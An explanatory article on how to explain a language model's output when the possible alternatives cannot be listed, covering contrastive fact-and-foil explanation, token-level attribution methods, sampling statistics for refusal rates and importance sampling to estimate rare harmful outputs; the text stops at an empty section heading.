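# Explaining a generative model's output when the alternatives cannot be listed

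## Why "why this output?" has no single answer for a text generator

A large language model is a computer program that takes a starting text, called the prompt, and continues it piece by piece. The continuation may be an answer, a summary, a refusal or a page of code. People who run these systems, and people affected by them, often want to know why the model produced a particular continuation. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people significantly affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, presume that this right covers why the system produced an output with some undesirable characteristic for the person affected.

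Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to answer questions like "why this output?", developed many of their methods on classifiers, which pick one label from a short fixed list such as "approve" or "decline". A text generator has too many possible outputs to list, and which one it produces depends partly on chance.

### How a language model writes

The unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Writing is a loop. The program feeds the whole text so far into the network, which computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

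$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Suppose the vocabulary held only "can't", "can" and "would", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "can't" rises to 87 percent. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

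In theory, the calculations before each token is drawn give the same result every time for the same text. Chance enters only at the draw, but it affects every later step because the new token becomes part of the input. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a story that begins with Billy waking up in a hotel or in a spaceship. A single draw decides between the two openings, which lead to very different stories.

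The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ of $L$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot that they are 71 and take lisinopril for their blood pressure, then asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The chatbot replies, "I can't advise on that. Ask your pharmacist." Counting each word and each full stop as one token, the reply has ten tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the whole reply had a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. Each token was likely, but this exact reply would come up only about once in nine runs. For a 200-token answer with the same probability per token, the result is roughly $4 \times 10^{-20}$.

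The texts a model could have produced instead are too numerous to list. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 (a round figure for illustration), there are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, texts of ten tokens. A machine that scored a billion of them a second would need about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but excluding the gibberish helps only when the text is short. With just three sensible candidates at each step, there are 59,049 possible ten-token replies and more than $10^{95}$ replies of 200 tokens.

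### Fact and foil

Philosophers of science have studied a version of this problem in ordinary events. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) discusses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "apple", the asker probably wants to know why Adam chose it over the other fruit in the garden. If the stress is on "eat", the alternative might be that Adam hands it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the question about eating but not the one about the apple. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. Speakers seldom state it, since in most conversations everyone knows what it is. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses the now common term "foil" for a member of that class that did not occur. The event that did occur is called the "fact".

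Whether a cause explains a fact depends on the foil, the alternative with which the fact is contrasted. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. Drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but it cannot explain why India had one rather than another country that was just as dry. A better explanation for that might be that the Indian government had failed to build up food reserves. Lipton proposes looking for a difference, meaning a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's case. He presents this as a sketch and concedes that real cases usually contain several differences, some with opposing effects.

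An explanation of why a generator produced one text rather than another may not explain why it produced that text rather than a third, even though a single run can produce only one of them. Lipton makes the same point about a race, which normally has one winner. If Johnson runs unusually well at high altitude and Christie does not, the altitude of the track may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie. But it does not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams if Williams also runs unusually well at high altitude.

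Lipton finds it peculiar to drop the foil and ask why this happened rather than anything else. Answering that question means working out what would have been different earlier if the event had not occurred, and usually far too many things could have been. The problem is worse for the chatbot than for the race. If the chatbot had not written those ten tokens, it might have written "I cannot advise on that", approved the ibuprofen, or replied in French, and each of those alternatives points to a different cause.

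Philosophers still dispute whether all scientific explanation is contrastive. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes one camp that says it must be, another that says it never really is, and a compatibilist view that the dispute is only about words. According to *In Memoriam Peter Lipton*, Lipton never argued that every demand for an explanation must be contrastive. The problem for text generators depends only on the weaker claim that changing the foil can change the answer.

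### How a list of labels supplies the foil

The question "why this output?" is rarely ambiguous for a classifier. Goethals and colleagues repeat a typical explanation from credit scoring, that the applicant would have received the loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower. Nobody has to specify that the question was "why refused rather than approved?", because the program has only those two outputs.

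In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) make explicit the alternative that a "why?" question can leave unstated. They call a classifier's full set of labels its event space. The label it chose is the fact, and every other label is a possible foil. One of their tasks is to guess a person's occupation from a short biography. For a Dr. Ismaili, who specialises in oral and maxillofacial surgery, they distinguish "why a dentist rather than an accountant?" from "why a dentist rather than a surgeon?" The biography also mentions a medical centre, which should count heavily against "accountant" but hardly at all against "surgeon". They warn that people who read an explanation without a stated foil will assume one anyway, possibly the wrong one. But a classifier's labels can be listed, so someone unsure which foil applies can go through them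 one by one.

A text generator has no list of all the whole texts it could have produced. It does have a list of alternatives at each step, since choosing the next token amounts to classification with the entire vocabulary as labels. But *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows that "why this output?" can lack a single answer even for one token. After "Can you stop the dog from", the model studied continues with "barking". The word "from" helps explain the "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". People who complain about a chatbot's output are also seldom asking about a single token.

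### Four choices that make the question definite

Without a list of labels to define the question, the asker has to choose which aspect of the output to explain, what to compare it with, what to vary, and what to hold fixed.

**What to explain.** Van Fraassen remarks that we only ever explain an event as an event of some kind. Physics can explain a uranium atom's decay as a decay, but not as a decay at this particular moment. The exact wording of a chatbot's reply is a bit like the exact moment of the decay, and what people want explained is usually something coarser, such as the fact that it refused. The device for saying so is an outcome map, a rule $R$ that assigns each whole text to a category or a score. For a multiple-choice question, Bigelow and colleagues let $R$ return the final answer, "A" or "B". For the pharmacy it could return "refuses" or "answers". The probability of a category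 $c$ is then the total probability of all the texts that fall into it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, R(y)=c} p(y \mid x)$$

Together, these probabilities form the outcome distribution. The map reduces $10^{47}$ texts to two outcomes and also merges texts that differ only in wording. Rauba and colleagues point out that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" may have quite different probabilities, though a patient would take them as the same advice.

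A classifier, another language model or a person has to apply the map, and any such judge makes mistakes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) had two language models sort replies to harmful requests into "refuse", "partial" and "comply" by the same rubric. They agreed on 89.1 percent of the replies that both labelled. Across 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, one judge gave more than one label to the replies for 32 percent of the prompts, and the other did so for 27.3 percent. Any explanation of "the refusals" therefore depends partly on which judge labelled the replies.

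The answer to "why this output?" depends partly on the foil, which is the alternative that the output is compared with. The foil may be one named alternative, another category under the outcome map, or whatever else the model tends to write for the same prompt. This last kind of foil varies with the prompt. *Generation Space Size* (2025) calls the set of outputs that a model could produce for a prompt the "generation space", and observes that some prompts have much larger spaces than others. For example, there are more ways to write an email than to write an email containing the word "Sam". The paper also distinguishes the model's generation space from the space of correct outputs. Someone whose foil is "the right answer" may therefore be comparing the output with a text that the model would almost never produce.

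**What to vary.** A feature of the prompt can accompany the behaviour without explaining it. Van Fraassen discusses a proposal on which a good answer makes the fact more probable than its alternatives, and objects that it would credit vitamin C with curing colds, because people who take it almost always recover, even though they would recover without it. Likewise, the chatbot might refuse nearly everyone who gives their age as 71, but also nearly everyone who doesn't. To find out whether the age matters, someone has to change it and check the response.

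The change can go in several places. Goethals and colleagues change the prompt, mostly by replacing words with underscores, and stress that the result depends on what replaces a word. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) change part of the output by keeping a model's text up to some sentence and having the model write the rest again. Jacovi and colleagues sometimes erase a concept from the classifier's internal representation of the input.

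The answer to "why this output?" depends on what the investigator holds fixed. Van Fraassen takes an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a carriage-builder blames a fatal road accident on the brakes and a civic planner blames it on the tall shrubbery at the bend. The planner takes the state of the car as given and the carriage-builder takes the roadside as given, so their answers rest on different imagined changes, and nobody can simply add them together. With a text generator, the things to hold fixed include the model, the temperature, any hidden instructions from the operator, the judge, and the random draws. The choice about the draws changes the meaning of the question most. An investigator can let them vary and see how the distribution of outcomes shifts, or fix them and get a same-noise counterfactual, which is the one text the model would have produced after the change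 with the same draws.

Someone who looks at the pharmacy chatbot's ten tokens and says "why did it say that?" could mean any of these:

| Question | What to explain | What to compare it with | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why "pharmacist" and not "doctor"? | The ninth token | One named token | The words of the prompt | The eight tokens before it |
| Why did it refuse? | The category "refuses" | The category "answers" | The words of the prompt | Model and settings, with the draws left free |
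| Where did the reply turn into a refusal? | A jump in the probability of "refuses" | The outcome distribution a token earlier | How much of the reply is already in place | The prompt, with later draws left free |
| Would this customer have got an answer without giving an age? | This one run | The text from the same run after the change | The customer's age | Everything else, including the draws |

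These questions could have different answers, all of them true. Perhaps the mention of lisinopril makes "pharmacist" more likely than "doctor", the word "safe" accounts for most of the refusals, the reply became a refusal at "can't", and leaving out the age would have changed nothing for this customer.

### Why a rerun may already remove the behaviour

People usually explain a classifier's decision by identifying a change to the input that would have changed the output. Goethals and colleagues point out a difficulty with doing this for generators, which is that running the system again on the same input might also change the output.

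Larsen measured how often this happens with refusals. He ran 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random draws) at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6 and 23.6 percent of the requests received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 0, which should remove all randomness, 4.9 to 12.0 percent still did. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the graphics processors and to an inconsistent judge. For one model, the judge's inconsistency alone produced at least 9 of the 81 changes.

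Most prompts were stable, and the unstable ones were concentrated in certain kinds of request. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable. In 20 runs, one of them got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. The tests covered only small models and harmful requests, so the rates may well differ elsewhere. But borderline requests are the ones where people want the output explained.

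Suppose the pharmacy chatbot refuses the customer's question 70 percent of the time. An investigator sees a refusal, deletes a word that has no effect, and reruns the prompt once. There is a 30 percent chance that the refusal disappears and the deleted word looks like its cause. If the investigator tries ten such deletions, one run each, the chance that at least one appears to work is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, about 97 percent. An effective deletion can also appear to do nothing, since one that cuts the refusal rate from 70 to 40 percent will still produce a refusal in 40 percent of single reruns. Rauba and colleagues conclude that comparing one output before a change with one output after it cannot separate the effect of the change from the randomness. Macar and colleagues make a similar criticism of causal claims based on a single written-out chain of reasoning, or on an average over a handful.

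Because a text generator samples its output at random, most answers about why it produced something have to concern probabilities. The question "Why did it refuse?" becomes "What about this prompt makes a refusal so likely?", and the answer might be that one phrase raises the refusal rate from 20 percent to 70 percent. That doesn't explain why a particular run was among the 70 percent that refused rather than the 30 percent that didn't, because runs with the same prompt and settings differ only in their random draws.

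Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), a text generator behaves much like a classifier, giving one output per prompt apart from differences caused by hardware rounding. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run gave the same label as the majority of runs 98.7 percent of the time under greedy decoding, against 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0. But an explanation found at temperature 0 explains the model's behavior at that setting, and the chatbot that refused the customer may have been running at a different one.

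## Comparing the chosen token with one named alternative

The simplest way to make "why this output?" definite is for the questioner to name the foil. Suppose someone asks why the pharmacy chatbot wrote "can't" rather than "can". If the two tokens have logits $z_t$ and $z_f$, the softmax formula gives

$$\ln \frac{p(y_t)}{p(y_f)} = \frac{z_t - z_f}{T}$$

The sum over the vocabulary appears in both tokens' probabilities and cancels in their ratio, so the other 50,000 or so tokens can be ignored. The explanation only has to account for the difference between the two tokens' logits. A word in the prompt that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change this difference, so it doesn't explain why the model produced one token rather than the other.

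### Contrastive explanations of classifiers

Jacovi and colleagues worked this out for classifiers. A neural classifier turns its input into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, and its last layer scores each label by multiplying $\mathbf{h}$ with a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ for that label. The fact $y^*$ beats the foil $y'$ when $\mathbf{u}^T\mathbf{h}$ is positive, where $\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{w}_{y^*} - \mathbf{w}_{y'}$. Only the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{u}$ affects this choice, so they project onto it and discard the rest:

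$$C(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^T}{\mathbf{u}^T\mathbf{u}}\,\mathbf{h}$$

They then remove a feature, either by masking words or by erasing a concept from $\mathbf{h}$, and measure how much the fact loses relative to the foil. With $p$ for the probabilities before the removal and $q$ for those after it, the measure is

$$\delta = \frac{p_{y^*}}{p_{y^*}+p_{y'}} - \frac{q_{y^*}}{q_{y^*}+q_{y'}}$$

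One of their classifiers predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Such classifiers tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. Erasing word overlap gave a $\delta$ of 0.433 for "entailment" against "neutral", but only 0.006 against "contradiction". So overlap helps explain why the classifier chose "entailment" over "neutral", but hardly explains why it didn't choose "contradiction".

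In a handful of examples, explanations computed without a foil usually highlighted the same words as one of the contrastive explanations. This suggests that an explanation with no stated foil may still contain an implicit one.

### From labels to next tokens

Yin and Neubig carried the idea over to language models in 2022 by adapting three existing methods. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th input token, meaning the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the model's score for $y$ as the next token. The most direct method is erasure. It sets $x_i$ to zero, runs the model again, and compares how much the chosen token $y_t$ and the foil $y_f$ each lose:

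$$S^*_E(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

Without a foil, the score is the first bracket alone. The following invented logits show how the formula applies to the last word of "Can you stop the dog from barking".

| Erased word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | Score with no foil | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
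|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 6 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| "stop" | 5 | 3 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "dog" | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| "from" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model continues "stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a foil (a named alternative), "from" looks most important. With "crying" or "walking" as the foil, "from" scores zero because all three verbs end in "-ing". The word "dog" scores highest against "crying", since dogs bark more than they cry, while "stop" scores highest against "walking", since people seldom want to stop a dog from walking. Yin and Neubig's explanations of GPT-2's actual prediction show the same pattern.

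Erasure needs a separate run of the model for every input token. The two cheaper methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the difference between the scores changes as $x_i$ changes slightly:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

The gradient norm $\lVert g^*(x_i)\rVert_1$ sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so it is never negative. It can show that a token matters, but not which candidate the token favours. The product $g^*(x_i)\cdot x_i$ can be positive or negative, so it can also show which candidate the token favours. It estimates the effect of erasing the token by assuming that the score changes linearly as $x_i$ shrinks to zero, which is only roughly true of a neural network.

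### Does naming the foil help?

Yin and Neubig first tested the methods on grammar, where the right explanation is known in advance. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical version with "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which is correct, so a good explanation should rank it first. In GPT-2, erasure without a foil ranked an average of 0.70 wrong tokens above the deciding word on this type of sentence, about the same as a random ranking (0.67). With the foil, the average fell to 0.14.

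The foil's benefit depended on where the deciding word was. In the full GPT-2 results, the deciding word was on average at least two tokens before the prediction in seven of the eleven sentence types, and for these the foil improved the ranking for all three methods, in all 21 comparisons. In the other four types, the deciding word usually came immediately before the prediction, and the foil helped in only 2 of 12 comparisons. This is probably because methods without a foil tend to favour the last token whatever the sentence, and in these four types the last token was usually the right answer. The evidence from GPT-Neo, the second model they tested, is weaker, with the foil improving the ranking in 18 of 33 comparisons.

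They also tested whether explanations help people predict the model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two candidate tokens, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Over 4,000 guesses, they were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation. Gradient-times-input explanations raised this to 64.0 percent without a foil and 65.6 percent with one. Erasure explanations raised it to 63.1 percent without a foil and 64.6 percent with one. The foil added about 1.5 percentage points, which is at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, the students were right only 52 percent of the time even with contrastive explanations, barely better than chance. The foil improved the students' opinion of the explanations much more than their predictions. They called erasure explanations useful 65 percent of the time with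 a foil and 47 percent without.

A common argument for contrastive explanations is that people naturally explain things this way. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found little support for this. They asked annotators to mark the words in 100 short biographies that showed why someone was, for example, a nurse, or why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Annotators marked an average of four words for the contrastive question and eight for the other. But annotators given different questions agreed with each other about as well as those given the same question, and explanations computed from the models matched the human ones about equally well with or without a named alternative. The classifiers had at most eight labels, so the result is weak evidence about a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Still, it suggests that the reason to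 name an alternative should be that it makes the question definite, rather than that people explain things this way.

### Where a single token is too small

Someone has to choose the foil, and for real errors there is often no good candidate. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, coding and work as an agent. For each failure, they looked for the earliest token at which the output went wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it. Four language models proposed which token was wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on. An alternative counted only if substituting it led to a correct result and its logit was more than 1 below that of the wrong token. This procedure found such a pair for about a fifth of the failures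 overall, ranging from 17.0 to 40.7 percent depending on the test.

Where a pair existed, the explanations were often informative. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where " and" would have complied. Tan and colleagues divided the difference between the two tokens' logits among the input tokens, working backwards through the network's layers. They found that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing a comma in the smallest model, though it clearly did in a larger one. But many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, and the method does not cover failures that build up over several steps.

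Another difficulty is that one meaning can have many wordings. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot follows "I" with "can't" 40 percent of the time, "cannot" 30 percent and "can" 30 percent. Deleting a word from the prompt changes these to 20, 50 and 30 percent. The two refusing words together still have 70 percent, but the log-odds of "can't" over "can" have dropped by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which makes the deleted word look like a cause of the refusal.

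Conversely, "can" might lead to "I can only suggest that you ask your pharmacist", which is still a refusal. The reply's first token, "I", could begin either a refusal or an answer, so explaining why the chatbot wrote "I" rather than "You" may not help explain why it refused. Finding the token at which the outcome is decided, if there is one, requires separate experiments.

### Scoring the input against a whole text

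Other methods explain the whole output at once by measuring how much it changes when part of the input is removed. This requires a way to turn text into a number.

An early attempt was *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value adds players to a team in random order and credits each with the average change that its arrival makes. For a classifier, the players are input tokens and the change is in the log-probability of each label. A text generator has too many possible outputs for that, so Enouen and colleagues borrowed a version designed for voting. Input tokens are the voters and generated answers are the candidates:

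$$\varphi_i = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\,[\,v(S+i) - v(S)\,]_+\,\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random set of the other input tokens, $v(S)$ lists the probability of every answer when the model sees only $S$, and the plus sign keeps only the increases. Enouen and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each $v(S)$ gives one answer probability 1 and all others 0. A token then gets credit for an answer whenever adding it to $S$ switches the model to that answer, so there is no need to list answers that never come up. They cut the time per explanation from 12–20 hours to around an hour by scoring whole documents first, then only the sentences and words inside the important ones, and by using other shortcuts.

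Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present a more general system called MExGen. They call a function that turns text into a number a scalarizer. When the model's probabilities are available, they take the original output $y^o$, of length $\ell$, and compute its average log-probability per token under an altered input $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y^o_t \mid y^o_{<t}, x)$$

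Here the model only scores the original text and writes nothing new. When the model returns only text, MExGen has it write a new output from the altered input and measures how similar that output is to the original. In the MExGen paper's illustration, the model answers "Where was Beyoncé born?" from a short biography. "She was born and raised in Houston" scores 1.0, "She was born in Houston" scores 0.4, and "Not in the context" scores 0.01.

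The simplest way to score a passage is to leave it out and record how far $S$ falls. MExGen can also drop several passages at a time, then either fit a linear model to the results (C-LIME) or average over combinations of neighbouring passages (L-SHAP). Like TextGenSHAP, it scores smaller units only within the larger ones that matter.

To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed passages starting with the top-ranked, up to 20 percent of the input's tokens, and measured how quickly the output's score fell. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, from a widely used software library, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B answering questions about short passages, L-SHAP scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. Leaving out one passage at a time was nearly as good as the more elaborate methods. MExGen also did better than asking a model to rank the passages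 itself, scoring 18.9 against 9.5 for Granite 3.3 8B on one set of news summaries. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the margin on another set was only 14.1 to 13.5, and leaving out one passage at a time tied with the model's own ranking.

In these comparisons, the same scalarizer usually produced MExGen's ranking and judged it. A high score therefore means that the method found the passages that affect that scalarizer's value, which may not be the passages a reader cares about. The choice of scalarizer can change the ranking considerably. For one summarization model, rankings based on log-probability correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on the other scalarizers. Log-probability rankings performed best when the judging scalarizer varied, but 57 percent of 88 machine-learning practitioners thought that a text-similarity scalarizer gave more faithful explanations, against 35 percent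 for log-probability.

### The foil hidden in the number

With log-probability, the foil is every other text the model could have written, combined. Probabilities add up to one, so when the original text becomes less likely, other texts become more likely, but the score doesn't show which. If deleting "for a sore knee" halves the probability of the pharmacy chatbot's exact reply, the score is the same whether the chatbot has become more likely to answer or has switched to "I cannot advise on that".

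Similarity scores reduce this problem because a close paraphrase still scores high. The foil then becomes "a text unlike this one", as judged by the investigator's chosen similarity measure. "I can advise on that" shares nearly all its words with the refusal, so a crude measure might rate the two as close despite their opposite meanings.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a large change in the probability of the decisive token. Suppose a deletion lowers the probability of "can't" from 0.8 to 0.1 and affects nothing else. The average log-probability of the ten-token reply falls by $(\ln 8)/10$, about 0.21. In a 200-token reply, the same change would lower it by about 0.01. *DeltaTrace* (2026) lets the investigator score only a chosen span of the stored response, which avoids this dilution. The foil is still anything else the model might have written in that span.

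Measuring how much a passage of the input matters also involves an implicit comparison, between the original prompt and a version with the passage removed or replaced. MExGen drops the passage, and TextGenSHAP replaces it with padding tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but lets it take any value in the vocabulary. A passage can matter when the original prompt is compared with one of these alternatives but not with another.

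Removing a passage also does not remove what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual page that correctly describes a programming command. If the model already knows the command, deleting the page barely changes the answer, so the page scores close to zero even though it supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues ranked passages with four attribution methods, before and after training a model on material that overlapped with the passages. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They regard this as a failure, since a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But a low score can correctly show that the model did not need the passage, while misleading readers who take it to mean that the passage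 does not support the answer.

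## Using samples in place of the full set of outputs

Scoring a stored output shows how likely the model is to write it again after a change, but not what the model would write instead. Running the model many times shows this directly. If every run uses the same prompt and settings, the share of outputs in a category estimates that category's probability. The sample can be a tiny fraction of the possible texts, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country.

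### How accurate an estimated rate is

Suppose an auditor runs the pharmacy chatbot $N$ times and finds that it refuses in a share $\hat p$ of the runs. The standard error, which measures how much this share would typically vary from one batch of runs to the next, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

With enough runs, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate in about 95 percent of such experiments. For a refusal rate of 70 percent, the formula gives the first two columns of figures below. The last column is for an outcome that never appeared in the sample.

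| Runs | Standard error | 95% margin | Highest plausible rate of an unseen outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | ±28 points | 26% |
| 30 | 8.4 points | ±16 points | 9.5% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | ±9 points | 3.0% |

Comparing two prompts takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If deleting a phrase lowers the refusal rate from 70 to 40 percent, the margin on that 30-point drop is ±42 points with ten runs of each prompt, ±24 with thirty, and ±13 with a hundred. Ten runs of each are therefore too few to establish even an effect this large.

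When an outcome appears in none or all of the runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results with a known true rate. Even with 100 results, its "95 percent" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code.

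For an unseen outcome there is also a simple bound. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of missing it in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a hundred runs produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a chatbot with 10,000 customers a day could give 300 of them dangerous answers.

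More runs reduce only the sampling error. If the judge mislabels some outputs, the estimate converges to the rate at which the judge applies the label, which may differ from the rate of the behaviour.

### Outputs too rare for an ordinary sample

Some outputs are so rare that hundreds of runs will probably miss them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models trained for safety. With one greedy run per request, Llama 3.1 8B produced a harmful output for 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 runs per request at temperature 1.0, it produced at least one for 74.0 percent. The figures for Qwen2.5 7B were 1.6 and 63.9 percent, so one run per request did not show the difference between the two models.

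The "at least one in 10,000" standard requires the judge, which in this case was another language model, to make very few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, that alone would put 63 percent of the requests in the harmful group. The judge seems to have been more accurate than that, because it flagged outputs for only 17.9 percent of the requests to another model, Olmo 3 7B. That implies at most about one false alarm in 50,000 outputs if false alarms were spread evenly. The false-alarm rate could still be higher for other models' outputs.

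Running every request 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful outputs more common. They sample $k$ outputs from this version and correct for the exaggeration:

$$\hat P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

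Here $p$ is the probability of the output under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the output harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the unsafe version's outputs are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful output then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 outputs drawn from the original model would include no harmful ones 95 percent of the time. But the method needs access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor of a commercial chatbot usually lacks.

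A precise estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to similar prompts. In the same study, ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this variation by measuring the probability for many prompts and extrapolating how the largest value grows as the number of prompts increases. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

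### Comparing two samples without choosing categories first

An auditor who knows which outcome matters can compare its rate under two prompts. When it isn't clear in advance what might change, Rauba and colleagues offer a method called distribution-based perturbation analysis, which tests whether a prompt edit changes the outputs in any way that a chosen similarity measure can detect. It has four steps:

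1. Run the model $k$ times on the original prompt, giving outputs $y_1, \dots, y_k$, and $k$ times on the edited prompt, giving $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$.
2. Compute how similar the outputs are in pairs. A separate model turns each output into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole text, and the similarity $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. One collection of similarities, $P_0$, covers pairs within the original sample, and the other, $P_1$, covers pairs that take one output from each sample:

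$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}$$

3. Measure how much $P_0$ and $P_1$ differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they don't overlap. The result, $\omega$, is the effect size.
4. Pool all $2k$ outputs, divide them at random into two groups of $k$, and compute $\omega$ again. Repeat this $B$ times and count the number of times, $c$, that the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

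$$\hat p = \frac{1+c}{1+B}$$

If the edit has no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt produced which output, so the real $\omega$ should look like the shuffled values. A small p-value means the real $\omega$ is unusually large compared with them. Shuffling reuses outputs the auditor already has, so it takes much less compute than running the model again.

The shuffling has to move whole outputs rather than individual similarities, because similarities that share an output are not independent. Suppose $k$ is 30 and the edit has no effect, but one of the original replies is in French and the other 59 replies are nearly identical. The French reply lowers 29 of the 435 similarities in $P_0$ (6.7 percent) and 30 of the 900 in $P_1$ (3.3 percent). Shuffling the 1,335 similarities as if they were independent gives a p-value of about 0.01, so a single odd reply looks like an effect of the edit.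 Shuffling the outputs moves the French reply together with all its similarities, and the p-value is 1.

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), which presented the first version of the method, had this flaw because it assumed that the similarities themselves could be shuffled. It reported that paraphrasing a question caused significant shifts in 5 percent of cases for GPT-3.5, 15 percent for GPT-4 and up to 45 percent for smaller models. Some of those shifts may be products of the shuffling. The 2025 version shuffles the outputs instead.

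### What the case studies found

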